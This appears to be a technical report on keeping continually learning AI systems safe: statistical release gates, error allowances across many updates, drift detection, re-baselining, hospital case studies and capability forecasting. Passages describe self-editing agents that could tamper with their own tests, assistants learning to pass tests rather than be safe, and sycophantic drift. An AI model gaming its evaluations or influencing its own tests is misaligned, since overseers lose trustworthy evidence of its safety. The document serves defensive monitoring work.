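Suppose the candidate gets 4 per cent of 2,000 cases wrong and δ is 0.05. The bound is 0.04 + √(ln 20 / 4,000), or about 6.7 per cent, so the candidate meets a 7 per cent limit.

The learning procedure must be able to return no solution, because users can ask for something impossible or for more certainty than their data can support. A deployed system would then keep using its current version, which may no longer be safe.

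The guarantee is also easy to misread, because δ limits the share of runs that release an unsafe model, not the share of released models that are unsafe. Suppose a procedure runs 1,000 times and produces 900 unsafe candidates and 100 safe ones. If 5 per cent of the unsafe candidates and half of the safe ones pass, it releases 45 unsafe models and 50 safe ones. Only 4.5 per cent of runs released an unsafe model, which is within the limit if δ is 5 per cent, but nearly half of the released models are unsafe.

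### Experiments with grades and insulin

Thomas and colleagues first used data on 43,303 Brazilian students to predict university grades from nine entrance exams. On average, three standard methods predicted grades that were too high for men and too low for women. *AI Safety*, a University of Massachusetts summary of the research, puts the difference at about 0.3 points on a four-point scale. Two versions of a Seldonian algorithm had to keep the difference within 0.05 points with 95 per cent probability. Both succeeded and never returned "no solution found". They used standard statistical approximations, so the 95 per cent figure is approximate.

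In a second experiment, the task was to predict whether a student's average would exceed 3.0, under five definitions of fairness. The Seldonian algorithms reliably met all five. Two existing fairness methods, Fairlearn and Fairness Constraints, each failed on at least one.

The third experiment, the closest to a system that learns in use, involved a calculator that tells a person with type 1 diabetes how much insulin to inject before a meal. The algorithm used records from a simulated patient to search for better settings, on condition that low blood sugar did not become more common. It never broke this condition in 200 trials, and it found improvements with one to five months of data. A standard algorithm often made low blood sugar more common, even though its objective penalised this.

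No failures in 200 independent trials would suggest a true failure rate below about 1.5 per cent. But that figure applies to the simulator, and Thomas and colleagues did not intend either algorithm for direct clinical use.

### Safe policy improvement

Seldonian algorithms grew out of work on safe policy improvement in reinforcement learning. A policy is the rule a system uses to choose its actions, and safe policy improvement means replacing it only when there is strong evidence that the new one is at least as good. Thomas, Theocharous and Ghavamzadeh published an early method in 2015 and applied this line of work to web advertising, where a bad policy loses clicks and customers.

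The new policy has not run yet, so evidence about it has to come from records of the old one. A common method, importance sampling, gives more weight to records of actions that the new policy would take more often. If the old policy showed an advert to 10 per cent of visitors and the new one would show it to 50 per cent, each recorded visit with the advert counts 0.5/0.1 = 5 times.

The weights multiply when a policy makes several decisions in a row. After ten such decisions, a single record could count almost ten million times. A few records would dominate the estimate, and the bound would be too loose for the policy to pass. The method therefore works best for short sequences of decisions and for policies close to the old one.

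In early methods, harm meant only a fall in the policy's main score. Seldonian algorithms let the user define harm separately, which matters when a change that raises the score also causes harm. For example, new insulin settings could improve a patient's average blood sugar but cause dangerous lows more often.

*Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with High-Confidence Safety Constraints* (2025) applies the Seldonian method, including the option to return no solution, to language models. *Conformal Policy Control* (2026) points out that Seldonian algorithms can certify the models they return but cannot regulate a model trained by someone else's algorithm.

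### Guarantees that old abilities survive

An update can meet its own safety limit and still damage something the old model did well. Li, Yu and colleagues (2024), in *A Retention-Centric Framework for Continual Learning with Guaranteed Model Developmental Safety*, therefore require that a new model do no worse than the old one on each of a list of protected tasks. Good average performance is not enough. If L*ₖ* is a model's expected loss on protected task *k*, then

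L*ₖ*(new) ≤ L*ₖ*(old) for every *k*.

During training, the algorithm compares the new model with the old one on examples of each protected task. If the new model does worse on a task, the algorithm gives that task more weight until performance recovers. A fixed weight works less well because some tasks are harder to retain than others.

Li and colleagues tested this on CLIP, a model that matches images with text, using photographs taken from cars. They improved its recognition of one kind of scene or weather while protecting its recognition of others, and repeated each experiment five times:

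| Target | Accuracy before | After, with 1,000 examples per protected task | After, with 4,000 examples per protected task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tunnel | 10.6% | 87.2%; no losses in 3 of 5 runs | 87.2%; no losses in 5 of 5 runs |
| Fog | 39.5% | 49.3%; no losses in 3 of 5 runs | 42.8%; no losses in 5 of 5 runs |
| Overcast | 73.6% | 78.3%; no losses in 1 of 5 runs | 75.3%; no losses in 5 of 5 runs |

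Established continual-learning methods nearly always lost accuracy on at least one protected task. Preventing any such loss, however, limited how much the model improved. When Li and colleagues used more protective examples, the gain on fog fell from about ten percentage points to three. When they improved the model twice in a row, the second update slightly reduced its accuracy on snow.

The mathematical guarantee is weaker than these results. If the new model does no worse on *n* examples of each of *m* protected tasks, then with probability at least 1 − δ its true loss on any of them has risen by no more than

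4C/*n*^α + 2√(ln(2*m*/δ) / 2*n*).

The constants C and α depend on the kind of model. With five protected tasks, 4,000 examples of each and δ = 0.05, the second term alone is about 0.05. If the loss is an error rate, the guarantee therefore allows a rise of five percentage points plus the first term. Five successful runs do not show that the procedure is reliable either, since one that fails 45 per cent of the time still has about a 5 per cent chance of succeeding five times in a row.

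For language models, the evidence is experimental. *LifeAlign* (Li, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) trained models on six sets of human preferences in sequence. Its method replays old examples, trains less strongly on preferences the model has already learned, and shrinks the part of each update that overlaps with earlier ones. It retained earlier preferences better than existing methods, but the experiments do not establish a maximum probability of losing one.

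### An error allowance for many updates

A 5 per cent risk may be acceptable once, but a system that updates every week takes that risk 52 times a year. Thomas and colleagues note that after *k* runs, the guarantee allows a probability of up to *k*δ that at least one released model was unsafe. With δ = 0.05, this bound reaches 1 after 20 runs, so the guarantee no longer limits the risk.

The simplest remedy is to divide the allowance. For 100 updates, each test gets δ = 0.05/100 = 0.0005. The candidate with errors in 4 per cent of 2,000 cases now has an upper bound of

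0.04 + √(ln 2,000 / 4,000) ≈ 0.084,

or 8.4 per cent, and fails the 7 per cent limit. The model and its test results are the same as before. Only the required certainty has changed.

The candidate would need the same error rate on about 4,200 cases to pass. This number rises slowly with the length of the series, to about 6,800 for 10,000 updates, because δ is inside a logarithm. But each update needs fresh cases, so a series of 100 updates would use more than 420,000 cases.

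A system with no planned end needs a risk allowance that never runs out. *Statistical Gödel Machines* (Wu, Yin and colleagues, 2025) provides one by allowing test number *k* a risk of δ/[*k*(*k* + 1)]. These risks never add up to more than δ, however many tests are run. The first test gets half of the allowance and the tenth gets less than 1 per cent. At the hundredth test, the 2,000 cases in the example would give an upper bound of about 9.5 per cent.

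A Gödel machine is a theoretical program that rewrites itself only after proving that the change is useful. Wu and colleagues replace the proof with a statistical test. They simulated 2,000 series of 40 proposed changes to a numerical program. When the program adopted any change that looked better on eight trial comparisons, it adopted at least one change that brought no real improvement in 76.5 per cent of the series. With the lifetime error allowance, this happened in none of them, but the tests needed about nine times as many comparisons. An ordinary 5 per cent test for each change also made no mistakes and needed slightly fewer comparisons than the allowance did, so this experiment does not show that the allowance was worth the extra comparisons.

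Strict tests also reject good updates. In a separate calculation, Wu and colleagues considered improvements of one fixed size. A test with δ = 0.05 would accept 28.7 per cent of them, and the stricter tenth test would accept 4.6 per cent.

In *Trustworthy Recursive Self-Improvement with Statistical Guarantees*, Gao, Qi and Cui (2026) found a similar problem in AI agents that revise their own instructions, memory and workflows. They compared several acceptance rules on question-answering and programming tasks. Two rules limited the probability of ever accepting a bad update, but one accepted no updates and the other accepted only three across all its runs.

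Gao and colleagues therefore limit the expected *share* of accepted updates that are bad. Each acceptance increases the allowance for error in later tests, because one bad update among 20 affects the share less than one among two. Under their rule, 2.8 per cent of accepted updates brought no improvement, compared with 45.6 per cent when the agent accepted any update that scored higher. Final scores were also about one percentage point higher on average.

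The formal guarantee is much looser than these results. With the experiment's settings, it allows an average of up to 30 per cent of accepted updates to each lower the score by ten percentage points or more. Limiting the share of bad updates is reasonable when a later update can repair the damage, but poorly suited to irreversible harm, such as helping someone build a weapon.

### What the guarantee assumes

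All these guarantees need fresh data, or a correction for reusing old data. Gao and colleagues' rule includes this correction because their agents learned from earlier results on the same pool of test questions. In one set of experiments, 23 per cent of accepted updates brought no improvement when the rule was used without the correction. A strong correction reduced that figure to zero, but they have no method for calculating from the data how strong the correction should be.

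The form of Hoeffding's inequality above also requires the cases to be independent. Suppose the 2,000 cases are messages from only 20 people, and each person's messages tend to produce the same errors. The cases may then provide little more evidence than 20 independent cases would. With 20 independent cases, the margin above the observed error rate would be 27 percentage points instead of 2.7.

The guarantee also depends on a measurable definition of harm. Low blood sugar is easy to define because a meter can detect it. Manipulation is much harder to define, and a developer would probably need human reviewers or another model to label it. If the labels miss half of the harmful answers, an observed rate of 4 per cent means a true rate of 8 per cent. Thomas and colleagues acknowledge that their framework does not prevent harms that its user never considered. For example, a Seldonian test for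 malware would not have stopped the sycophantic update to GPT-4o.

Finally, the people and situations the system encounters after release have to resemble those in the test data. Ordinary drift can make them differ, and so can the update itself.

### When the system changes its users

Suppose a health assistant gives bad advice on 3 per cent of routine questions and 13 per cent of serious ones. When the developer tests an update, 10 per cent of questions are serious, so the overall rate is 0.9 × 3 + 0.1 × 13 = 4 per cent, and the update passes the 7 per cent limit. But the new version sounds more reassuring, and people begin to ask it about symptoms they would previously have taken to a doctor. Once half of the questions are serious, the rate is 8 per cent, even though the test was correct for the questions people asked before the release.

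If the assistant then learns from these conversations, it also influences its own training data. Sengupta (2026), in *Self-Evolving Agents with Anytime-Valid Certificates*, explains that many guarantees for learning systems, including safe policy improvement, assume conditions that the learner does not control. When a system breaks this assumption, the guarantee no longer applies, although the system may still be safe.

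A developer can still offer a weaker guarantee about the users and questions in the test as of a stated date, and can renew it with data collected after each step of a gradual release. These data support a claim about current conditions, but not about how people will react to the next version.

A developer who can limit the size of the change can also add a safety margin. If at most a share *s* of cases changes in kind, the error rate can rise by at most *s*. In the example with an upper bound of 6.7 per cent and a limit of 7 per cent, this leaves room for only 0.3 per cent of cases to change, far less than the change in the health assistant's questions.

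Another result concerns whether repeated retraining settles down. Sengupta draws on the theory of performative prediction, which studies models that change the data they later meet. Let ε measure how strongly a change in the model shifts the data. For losses with a suitable smooth, bowl-like shape, retraining settles if

ε < γ/β,

where γ and β are the loss's minimum and maximum curvature. The ratio εβ/γ shows how the effects build up. If it is 0.5, a change of size 1 leads to a further change of at most 0.5, then 0.25, and so on. If it exceeds 1, the changes may keep growing.

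This condition is hard to check for a language model because its loss does not have the required shape. A system can also settle in a bad state. For example, an assistant that flatters people, and then learns from people who have come to expect flattery, may be stable.

Sengupta's own design keeps the main model frozen. Learning can change only the agent's tools and instructions and a small component that chooses between written strategies. This makes changes easier to measure. In single runs on 52 programming tasks, the design raised the number solved from 24 to 28 with one model and from 29 to 34 with another. These runs left out the statistical gate for changes to the tools and instructions because it was too slow, so they do not test the gate's guarantee. Sengupta leaves open whether the original guarantees still hold under the feedback.

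### A safety case for a procedure

In a safety case for a procedure, the main claim would be that over a stated number of updates, the probability of releasing any model that exceeds a defined level of harm is at most δ. The case would need evidence for several supporting claims:

| Supporting claim | Evidence |
|---|---|
| The measure captures the harm | Analysis of hazards, and comparison of automatic labels with expert judgements |
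| The test data are fresh and represent use | Sampling records, dates, and logs of who has had access |
| The statistical test works | A proof for the exact rule, and trial runs with candidates known to be unsafe |
| The learner cannot influence the test | Access controls on the test data, the scoring software and the error allowance |
| Users receive the model that passed | Checksums of the tested and released files |
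| Rejecting an update is safe | Current evidence about the version that stays in use, and a limit on how long it may stay |

The access controls matter most for agents that can edit their own software. Wu and colleagues put the evaluator, the test data and the record of the error allowance in a layer that the learner cannot alter. Their system reserves part of the allowance before it reveals any test results. Failed and interrupted tests also use up the allowance, so a developer cannot keep restarting tests until a candidate passes.

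They demonstrated this with an image classifier. The first update improved accuracy by 11.9 percentage points on 25,000 test draws, and the system adopted it. A second update had looked 0.4 points better during development but showed no gain in the safety test, so the system kept the first. An outside assessor could check the records, which include checksums, every test result and the allowance used. But two updates are far too few to show that the error rate would hold over a long series.

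Certifying a model that passed the gate does not certify the training method that produced it. Wu and colleagues explain that evidence about a training method must come from repeated, independent training runs. Even that evidence would describe the method's average result, and some individual models could be much worse. The procedure therefore needs a final test of each model before release, however reliable its training has been.

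### Why general-purpose models fit badly

*A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (Lee, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) gives several reasons why traditional safety cases do not suit modern AI, and these apply to learning procedures too. Developers discover many of a model's abilities only after training, so they cannot list every harm beforehand. Many tasks have no settled right answer to measure errors against. When another firm supplies the underlying model, part of the learning procedure is outside the developer's control.

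Testing for rare harms also requires very large samples. To show with 95 per cent confidence that a model gives dangerous help in fewer than one in a million conversations, a developer would need about three million independent conversations with no failures. Splitting the 5 per cent chance of error equally across 100 updates would raise this to about 7.6 million conversations per update. A random sample may also include few skilled attackers, who search for inputs on which a model fails.

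Systems that learn separately for each user face a further shortage of data. Few people have 2,000 conversations with an assistant between updates, let alone 2,000 that somebody has checked for harm. A developer could test the shared learning rule on data pooled from many users, but the results would support a claim about the average user, and the person whose assistant has learned something dangerous may be unusual.

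The method is more practical for narrow decisions that an assistant makes many times. A retailer could use it for a component that learns when to approve refunds, since staff can check a few thousand decisions and agree on which were wrong.

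## Watch for drift and re-baseline against a reference

Release checks cannot cover everything that will happen to a system in use. Another approach lets the system keep learning and relies on the operator to notice when it drifts from the version testers assessed. The operator chooses a reference, keeps measuring the system against it, and stops or corrects the learning if the gap grows too large. Barez, of the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, suggests a regulatory version called continuous certification, in which regulators would watch a model's behaviour in real time instead of approving it once.

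Drift monitoring works only if the operator catches departures from the reference in time. Three weeks may be soon enough to notice that a system is misreading slightly more invoices, but far too late if an assistant has begun to help people make weapons. The method therefore suits harms that are individually small and reversible.

### What can change

The inputs can change, as when a hospital starts to see older patients. The right answer for the same input can change, as when a new strain of a disease makes familiar symptoms more dangerous. The system itself can also change as it learns. An adaptive system may undergo all three changes at once, and one can hide another. For example, a system that is getting worse may look stable because its cases are getting easier.

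Running a frozen copy of the assessed version beside the live system helps to separate these causes. The copy runs in shadow, as a candidate update does before release. Suppose both versions had an error rate of 4 per cent at release, and six months later the live system's rate is 7 per cent and the frozen copy's is 9 per cent. The task has become harder, and learning has offset two of the five percentage points of added error. If the frozen copy were still at 4 per cent, the learning would be the likely cause of the decline.

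Burgon, Sahiner and colleagues (2026), in *Learning, Potential, and Retention*, turn this comparison into a calculation for medical devices that manufacturers update in steps. Let S(M | D) be the score of model M on test data D, with M₀ and D₀ the old model and data and M₁ and D₁ the new ones. Then

learning = S(M₁ | D₁) − S(M₀ | D₁)

potential = S(M₀ | D₀) − S(M₀ | D₁).

Learning is how much higher the new model scores than the old model on the new data. Potential is how much the old model's score drops from the old data to the new data. The change in the reported score equals learning minus potential, so a higher score does not prove that the model improved. In one illustration, the score rises from 0.6 to 0.8 although learning is zero, because the new test data are easier.

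The third measure, retention, is the new model's average score on earlier test sets, with older sets counting for less. At the rate of decay that Burgon and colleagues use, each set has about 61 per cent of the weight of the next newer one. After ten updates, the original data therefore contribute only about 0.4 per cent of the result. This weighting makes sense when the old patients no longer resemble the current ones. An assessor who wants to know whether the model has kept its original safe behaviour should check the score on the original data separately.

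A frozen copy can make more errors either because the inputs have become harder or because the right answers have changed. To tell which, the operator also has to examine the inputs alone. If they look the same as before but the frozen copy makes more errors, the right answers have probably changed.

### How detectors work

The simplest detectors compare a recent batch of data with a reference batch. One common measure is the maximum mean discrepancy, or MMD. Let *x* and *x*′ be cases from the reference batch, *y* and *y*′ cases from the recent one, and *k* a function that scores how similar two cases are. Then

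MMD² = E[*k*(*x*, *x*′)] + E[*k*(*y*, *y*′)] − 2E[*k*(*x*, *y*)],

where E means the average. If both batches come from the same distribution, cases are as similar between batches as within them, and the terms cancel. To allow for chance, software can shuffle the batches together many times and count how often a random split gives an equally large value.

This comparison doesn't need correct answers, so it can run as soon as the data arrive. Its weakness is that it also flags harmless changes. In *Tracking the risk of a deployed model and detecting harmful distribution shifts*, Podkopaev and Ramdas (2021) altered images of handwritten digits in several ways. Only moving the digit within the image consistently reduced the classifier's accuracy, though to a person it looked like the least serious change. They recommend raising an alarm when errors increase, not whenever the data change.

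The cumulative sum, a method from factory quality control, does this by adding up small excesses over time:

S*ₜ* = max(0, S*ₜ*₋₁ + *error* − *reference* − *allowance*).

The allowance is the excess over the reference that the operator is willing to ignore. Days below the reference plus the allowance reduce the sum, but never below zero. The operator raises an alarm when the sum reaches a set level.

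Suppose the reference error is 4 per cent, the allowance is 0.5 percentage points and the alarm level is 3 points. From release, the error rises by 0.05 points a day:

| Day | Error (%) | Excess over reference and allowance (points) | Cumulative sum (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 4.50 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| 15 | 4.75 | 0.25 | 0.75 |
| 20 | 5.00 | 0.50 | 2.75 |
| 21 | 5.05 | 0.55 | 3.30 |

The alarm comes on day 21, when the error rate is only about one percentage point above the reference. If the system handles 100,000 cases a day, by then it has made about 11,500 more errors than it would have at a 4 per cent error rate.

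The example assumes that the operator knows the exact error rate. With 200 labelled cases a day, chance alone would typically move the measured rate by about 1.4 points. By a standard approximation, these settings would cause a false alarm about once a month. With 2,000 labelled cases a day, false alarms would be very rare. An operator with few labels has to raise the alarm level and accept a longer delay.

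### Tests that stay valid under constant checking

An ordinary statistical test has its stated false-alarm rate only if the operator looks once, at a sample size chosen beforehand. An operator who repeats the test every day gets a new chance of a false alarm each time. Podkopaev and Ramdas avoid this by using confidence bounds that hold at all times simultaneously. Their rule raises an alarm when

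L*ₜ* > U + ε,

where L*ₜ* is a lower bound on the average error since monitoring began, U is an upper bound on the error under the original conditions, and ε is the increase the operator will tolerate. As long as the true average stays within the tolerance, the probability of ever raising an alarm is at most a chosen value δ, however often the operator checks.

An average taken since the start responds slowly to late changes. Suppose a system's error rate is 4 per cent for 200 days and then jumps to 14 per cent. With a tolerance of five points, the average needs another 200 days to reach the limit of 9 per cent. One remedy is to start an additional test at every time step and respond to the first that raises an alarm. This weakens the guarantee, which then limits how often false alarms occur on average but no longer limits the chance of ever having one.

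Another family of tests, conformal test martingales, treats monitoring as a series of bets. Each new case receives a number *p* between 0 and 1, where a small value means the case is unusual compared with the reference cases. If nothing has changed, every value of *p* is equally likely. The detector starts with an imaginary stake of £1 and might bet on unusual cases by multiplying the stake by 1.5 − *p* each time, so a case with *p* = 0.1 raises the stake by 40 per cent and one with *p* = 0.9 lowers it by 40 per cent.

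If nothing has changed, the average multiplier is 1, so no strategy makes money on average. The probability that the stake ever grows by a factor of *c* is at most 1/*c*. A hundredfold gain is therefore strong evidence of a change, and 14 cases in a row with *p* = 0.1 would produce a gain that large.

*WATCH* (Prinster, Han and colleagues, 2025) compared this approach with a test by Podkopaev and Ramdas on three data sets in which the relation between inputs and answers changed. Both had a false-alarm limit of 1 per cent. The martingales took 116 to 190 cases on average to detect the change, and the other test took 537 to 803.

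But standard martingales can be too sensitive. In another experiment, they raised alarms over a harmless change in the inputs. WATCH reduces this problem by adjusting the reference cases to resemble the new inputs. It also runs a second martingale on the inputs alone, which helps to identify the cause. If only the main martingale raises an alarm, the right answers have probably changed. Prinster and colleagues monitored models that had finished training, so in a system that keeps learning, this detector fits most naturally on the frozen copy.

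All of these methods take longest to detect small changes. *Sequential change detection via backward confidence sequences* (2023) shows, for its own method, that the expected detection delay shrinks as the harm grows. Slow drift is therefore harder to catch than a sudden failure, though it may eventually do as much damage.

### Fixed and moving references

In the worked example, the operator compared every day's error with the original 4 per cent. Suppose the operator instead resets the reference each week to the current error. The error rises by at most 0.35 points before the next reset, which is less than the allowance of 0.5, so the cumulative sum stays at zero and the alarm never sounds. After a year, the error has risen by about 18 points, to 22 per cent. This is the same bio-creep that can affect staged updates.

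A moving reference is still useful for detecting sudden changes. If a faulty update raises the error by three points overnight, a comparison with last week will show it clearly, even if the error was already drifting. An operator can run both comparisons, as long as only the one against the fixed reference decides whether the total change is acceptable.

The choice of reference also affects how much drift researchers find in real systems. Kolla, Linn and colleagues (2025), in *Performance Drift in a Nationally Deployed Population Health Risk Algorithm*, studied a model that the US Veterans Health Administration uses to estimate which patients will die or enter hospital within 90 days. Among the tenth of patients with the highest scores, the share who did die or enter hospital fell from 18.3 per cent in 2016, the year of the model's training data, to 14.3 per cent in 2020, with an estimated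 18,288 additional false positives. When 2019 is the reference, the share fell from 15.7 to 14.3 per cent, with 7,122 additional false positives.

Despite this drift, the model may not have become worse at ranking patients. The share of all patients who died or entered hospital fell from 3.8 to 3.0 per cent over the period. If a model always flags the top tenth, a fall of that size would by itself reduce the share among flagged patients from 18.3 to about 14.5 per cent. The model still flagged 48 per cent of the patients who died or entered hospital. Retraining might therefore have achieved little, and flagging fewer patients might have been a better response. Kolla and colleagues also found that removing the inputs that had changed most did not reduce the drift.

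Some hospitals already use a fixed reference. *Ensuring fair, safe, and interpretable artificial intelligence-based prediction tools* describes a cancer-care model that can stay in use only while its AUC, a measure of how well it separates positive from negative cases, remains within 0.10 of the originally validated model's AUC. The rule also applies to separate groups of patients. A margin of 0.10 is wide, but the total loss in AUC cannot exceed it, even if the loss builds up through many small changes.

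A fixed reference can also become outdated, and as Burgon and colleagues note, a test set becomes less reliable if developers reuse it for many updates. Developers can address both problems by keeping the required level of performance fixed and measuring it on new cases as they collect them. When the right answers change, experts also have to relabel the old cases, or the test will count the system's correct answers as errors.

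### Re-baselining step by step

Sometimes the operator has good reason to adopt a new reference. The system may have improved, or its job may have changed so much that the old comparison means little. Re-baselining is safe only if it is a deliberate decision based on a new assessment. A careful version has five steps:

1. **Take a snapshot.** The operator suspends learning and saves everything that affects behaviour, including the weights, memory, tools, instructions and the state of the learning rule.
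2. **Reassess the snapshot in full.** Testers repeat the original assessment and add tests for new abilities and conditions. Repeating only the test that raised the alarm could miss other changes, as in the CodeBot example.
3. **Compare it with the original and the last reference.** The comparison with the last reference shows what has changed recently, and the comparison with the original shows the total.
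4. **Sign it off.** Someone who does not run the learning accepts or rejects the new reference and records why. The record should also state how long the assessment is valid and what behaviour would end it early, as *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* recommends for safety cases.
5. **Store a way back.** The operator keeps the previous reference and checks that it can still run with current software and data.

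Separate limits make the third step effective. Suppose a new reference's error rate may be at most one percentage point above the last reference's and at most two points above the original's. The original error rate is 4 per cent, and successive snapshots have error rates of 4.9, 5.8 and 6.7 per cent. Each is 0.9 points worse than the one before, but the third fails because it is 2.7 points worse than the original.

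Going back to an earlier snapshot removes everything the system has learned since then, including useful corrections. The old version may also do worse than the current one if conditions have changed. An operator who has kept a frozen copy running will know how well it handles current cases. Detailed logs of what the system learned, which Barez also proposes, could help engineers find the bad lessons and retrain without them.

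### What monitoring has found in hospitals

Medicine offers some of the best evidence on these detectors in real conditions, although most of it comes from models that do not learn in use. Kore, Abbasi Bavil and colleagues (2024), in *Empirical data drift detection experiments on real-world medical imaging data*, studied 239,235 chest X-rays taken at a Canadian hospital group before and after the arrival of COVID-19. The classifier's average AUC hardly changed during the first wave, but an MMD test on the images and the model's outputs detected the disease's arrival after a delay.

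The test's sensitivity varied in ways that Kore and colleagues could not explain. With 4,000 images in each batch, it detected a 5 per cent increase in patients aged 18 to 35, but it detected an increase in patients over 65 only when that increase reached 30 per cent. The test was also less sensitive with smaller batches. It detected a 40 per cent increase in male patients with 4,000 images, but with 500 it detected none of the increases the researchers tried. A small clinic might need months to collect 4,000 X-rays.

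*Detecting and Remediating Harmful Data Shifts* (Subasri, Krishnan and colleagues, 2025) used records of 143,049 patients at seven Toronto hospitals to simulate the deployment of a model that predicts death in hospital within two weeks. The shift detector found no change when it compared the pandemic as a whole with earlier data. With a moving 14-day window, it found one in April 2020, during the first wave. Long windows can therefore average out a short disturbance. Changes in how often one hospital ordered two blood tests also caused shifts, and the AUC fell by 0.12 for patients with respiratory disease.

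Subasri and colleagues then used detected shifts to trigger further training, which significantly improved the model's performance during the pandemic. This use of drift detection is promising, but it starts learning instead of stopping it, and somebody still has to compare the retrained model with the original.

Monitoring can also give reassurance, although this is harder to interpret. *Detecting changes in the performance of a clinical machine learning tool* (Schinkel, Boerman and colleagues, 2023) followed a model in Amsterdam that predicts whether a blood culture will reveal an infection. The model ran on live data for a year without showing doctors its predictions. Monthly control charts raised no alarm about its performance, even though the share of patients admitted to hospital fell beyond its expected range. But there were only about 250 visits a month, and the monthly AUC varied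 between 0.68 and 0.86, so the charts could easily have missed a moderate decline.

After an alarm, operators still have to decide whether the change calls for action. *Open questions and research gaps for monitoring and updating AI-enabled tools* notes that a statistically significant change may be too small to matter to patients, and that the acceptable loss probably depends on the use. Problems can also occur without an alarm. *From model failure to system harm* warns that operators who track only how well a model separates cases can miss delays, extra work for staff and harm to particular groups.

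### When the right answers are late or missing

Error-based detectors require data on which outputs were wrong. The veterans' algorithm predicts events over 90 days, so its operators cannot fully score a prediction until that period ends. Acting on a model's outputs can also prevent anyone from finding out whether they were right. If doctors stopped ordering blood cultures for low-risk patients because of the Amsterdam tool, nobody would learn which of those patients had an infection.

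Where labels are slow or expensive, Kore and colleagues recommend monitoring the inputs continually and paying experts to label cases only when the inputs change. This would miss cases where the right answers change but the inputs look the same, so the operator should also label a small random sample at regular intervals.

Another response is to let a second model do most of the labelling and use people to correct its bias. Zhang, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *Prediction-Powered Risk Monitoring of Deployed Models for Detecting Harmful Distribution Shifts*, estimate the error rate in a way that, in its simplest form, is

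J*ᵤ* + (H − J).

J*ᵤ* is the error rate that the labelling model finds in cases no person has checked. H and J are the error rates that people and the labelling model find in a smaller set that both have checked. Suppose the labelling model marks 6 per cent of the unchecked answers as wrong. In the smaller set, people find errors in 9 per cent and the model in 7 per cent. The estimate is 6 + (9 − 7) = 8 per cent. Because of the correction (H − J), a poor labelling model makes the estimate less precise but does not bias it.

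They tested the method on a small language model that answered questions. At each step, they had one answer with a human label and 15 without. Harder questions began at step 200, and the average error passed the permitted limit at step 280. The alarm came at about step 500, compared with 530 when they used only human labels. With a stronger labelling model, it came at about step 450. Many wrong answers would still reach users before the alarm.

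Schirmer, Jazbec et al. (2025), in *Monitoring Risks in Test-Time Adaptation*, go further and monitor image classifiers that keep updating, without any labels from live use. They compare the average error of the whole series of updated models with the error of the original model, so the reference stays fixed. They use the model's uncertainty as a proxy for its errors and recalibrate that proxy on old labelled data as the model changes. When they deliberately made one model learn too fast, it began to give the same answer for every image, and the monitor soon detected the failure.

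The result is encouraging because an adapting model can become confidently wrong. But the guarantee depends on an assumption about how well uncertainty separates right answers from wrong ones, and checking that assumption in live use requires labels that are missing. Schirmer and colleagues also acknowledge that the delay may be too long where a late alarm does much more harm than a false one.

### What to measure in a language model

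A general-purpose assistant has no single error rate. An operator could run a fixed set of tests every day or week and track at least three kinds of behaviour:

| Behaviour | Possible tests | Changes that should raise an alarm |
|---|---|---|
| Refusals | Harmful requests, both plain and disguised, and harmless ones that sound dangerous | More harmful answers, or more needless refusals |
| Honesty | Questions with known answers, some from users who state a false belief, and questions nobody can answer | More agreement with false beliefs, or more invented answers |
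| Capability | Everyday tasks, and tests of dangerous skills such as exploiting software | A fall in everyday skills, or a rise in dangerous ones |

Failure rates make drift easier to see than success rates do. If an assistant's refusals of harmful requests fall from 98 to 96 per cent, the share it answers doubles from 2 to 4 per cent. Tracking many behaviours increases false alarms. With 20 independent tests, each with a 5 per cent false-alarm rate, the chance of at least one false alarm is 64 per cent. The operator can keep that chance below 5 per cent by lowering each test's rate to 0.25 per cent, but each test then takes longer to detect a real change.

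Any model that grades the answers must stay fixed, or the operator will not know whether the assistant or the grader has drifted. People should also check a sample of the grades, because a fixed grader may do badly on new kinds of conversation.

If the assistant learns separately for each user, the operator can test only a sample of the copies. Suppose none of 300 randomly chosen copies fails. The operator can then be 95 per cent confident that fewer than 1 per cent of all copies would fail, but with a million users that still allows for nearly 10,000 unsafe copies. The operator would also need access to what the assistant has learned about the sampled users, which raises privacy concerns.

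Barez suggests also looking inside the model. If researchers could identify, for example, the 50 internal features that produce refusals, they could check after every update whether these were intact. They might notice damage before it affected behaviour, and would not have to sample from an endless range of prompts. Current methods for finding such features assume a model that does not change, so this is a research goal that operators cannot yet rely on.

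### When the tests become lessons

An assistant that learns from every conversation also learns from its testers' conversations, so repeated tests can change the system they are meant to measure. Barez warns that such an assistant may learn to pass the tests rather than to be safe. Its scores would then improve while its behaviour with ordinary users stayed the same or got worse.

The usual solution is to suspend learning during tests. The operator copies the system's current state, tests the copy with updates switched off, and deletes it afterwards, so the live system never receives the test questions. If the system is an agent that keeps notes or writes files, the copy also needs its own memory store, files and accounts, because a test could otherwise leave a note that the live system later reads.

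Suspending learning during tests solves the direct problem, but developers can still overfit to the test questions by adjusting the learning rule whenever a score falls. Adding new questions reduces this risk, though testers need to keep some old ones to compare the current model with the original. The model may also still recognise a test by its style, which testers can make harder by including requests that resemble real users' conversations.

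Tests on a copy that cannot learn also don't show what a hostile user could teach the live system next. To study this, testers can leave learning on in a disposable copy, give it several sessions of misleading feedback, and measure how its refusals have changed.

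## Forecast how a learning system will develop

Drift monitoring detects a change only after it has happened, whereas Pacchiardi and colleagues want evaluators to anticipate it. They accept that nobody can retest every user's version of a general-purpose assistant after every step of learning, so they propose evaluating how a system's behaviour changes as it gains experience. Evaluators would explore the ways it could change before release and then predict how each deployed copy will change.

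Knowing what a system will learn may not be enough to forecast its safety, because the order in which it learns can also matter. In *Preserving Safety During Sequential Fine-Tuning*, Ruellan and Benavides-Prado (2026) trained small language models on three harmless tasks, in all six possible orders: writing code, summarising German text and answering science questions. Before this training, Llama-3-8B complied with 5.8 per cent of a set of harmful requests. After all three tasks, it complied with between 19.6 and 52.1 per cent, depending on the order. The rate was only 10.4 per cent after training on science questions alone, but it averaged 47.7 per cent after the sequences that ended with them.

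### Behavioural profiles

A system's internal state is hard to forecast directly because it may contain billions of numbers, arranged differently in each system, and most of them do not correspond to any recognisable behaviour. Psychologists have a similar difficulty with people, so they describe them by stable traits instead of their genes and entire past. Pacchiardi and colleagues likewise summarise a system in a behavioural profile of its capabilities and propensities. Capabilities are what the system can do, such as planning many steps ahead or helping with chemical synthesis. Propensities are what it tends to do in given conditions, such as refusing a request or answering honestly.

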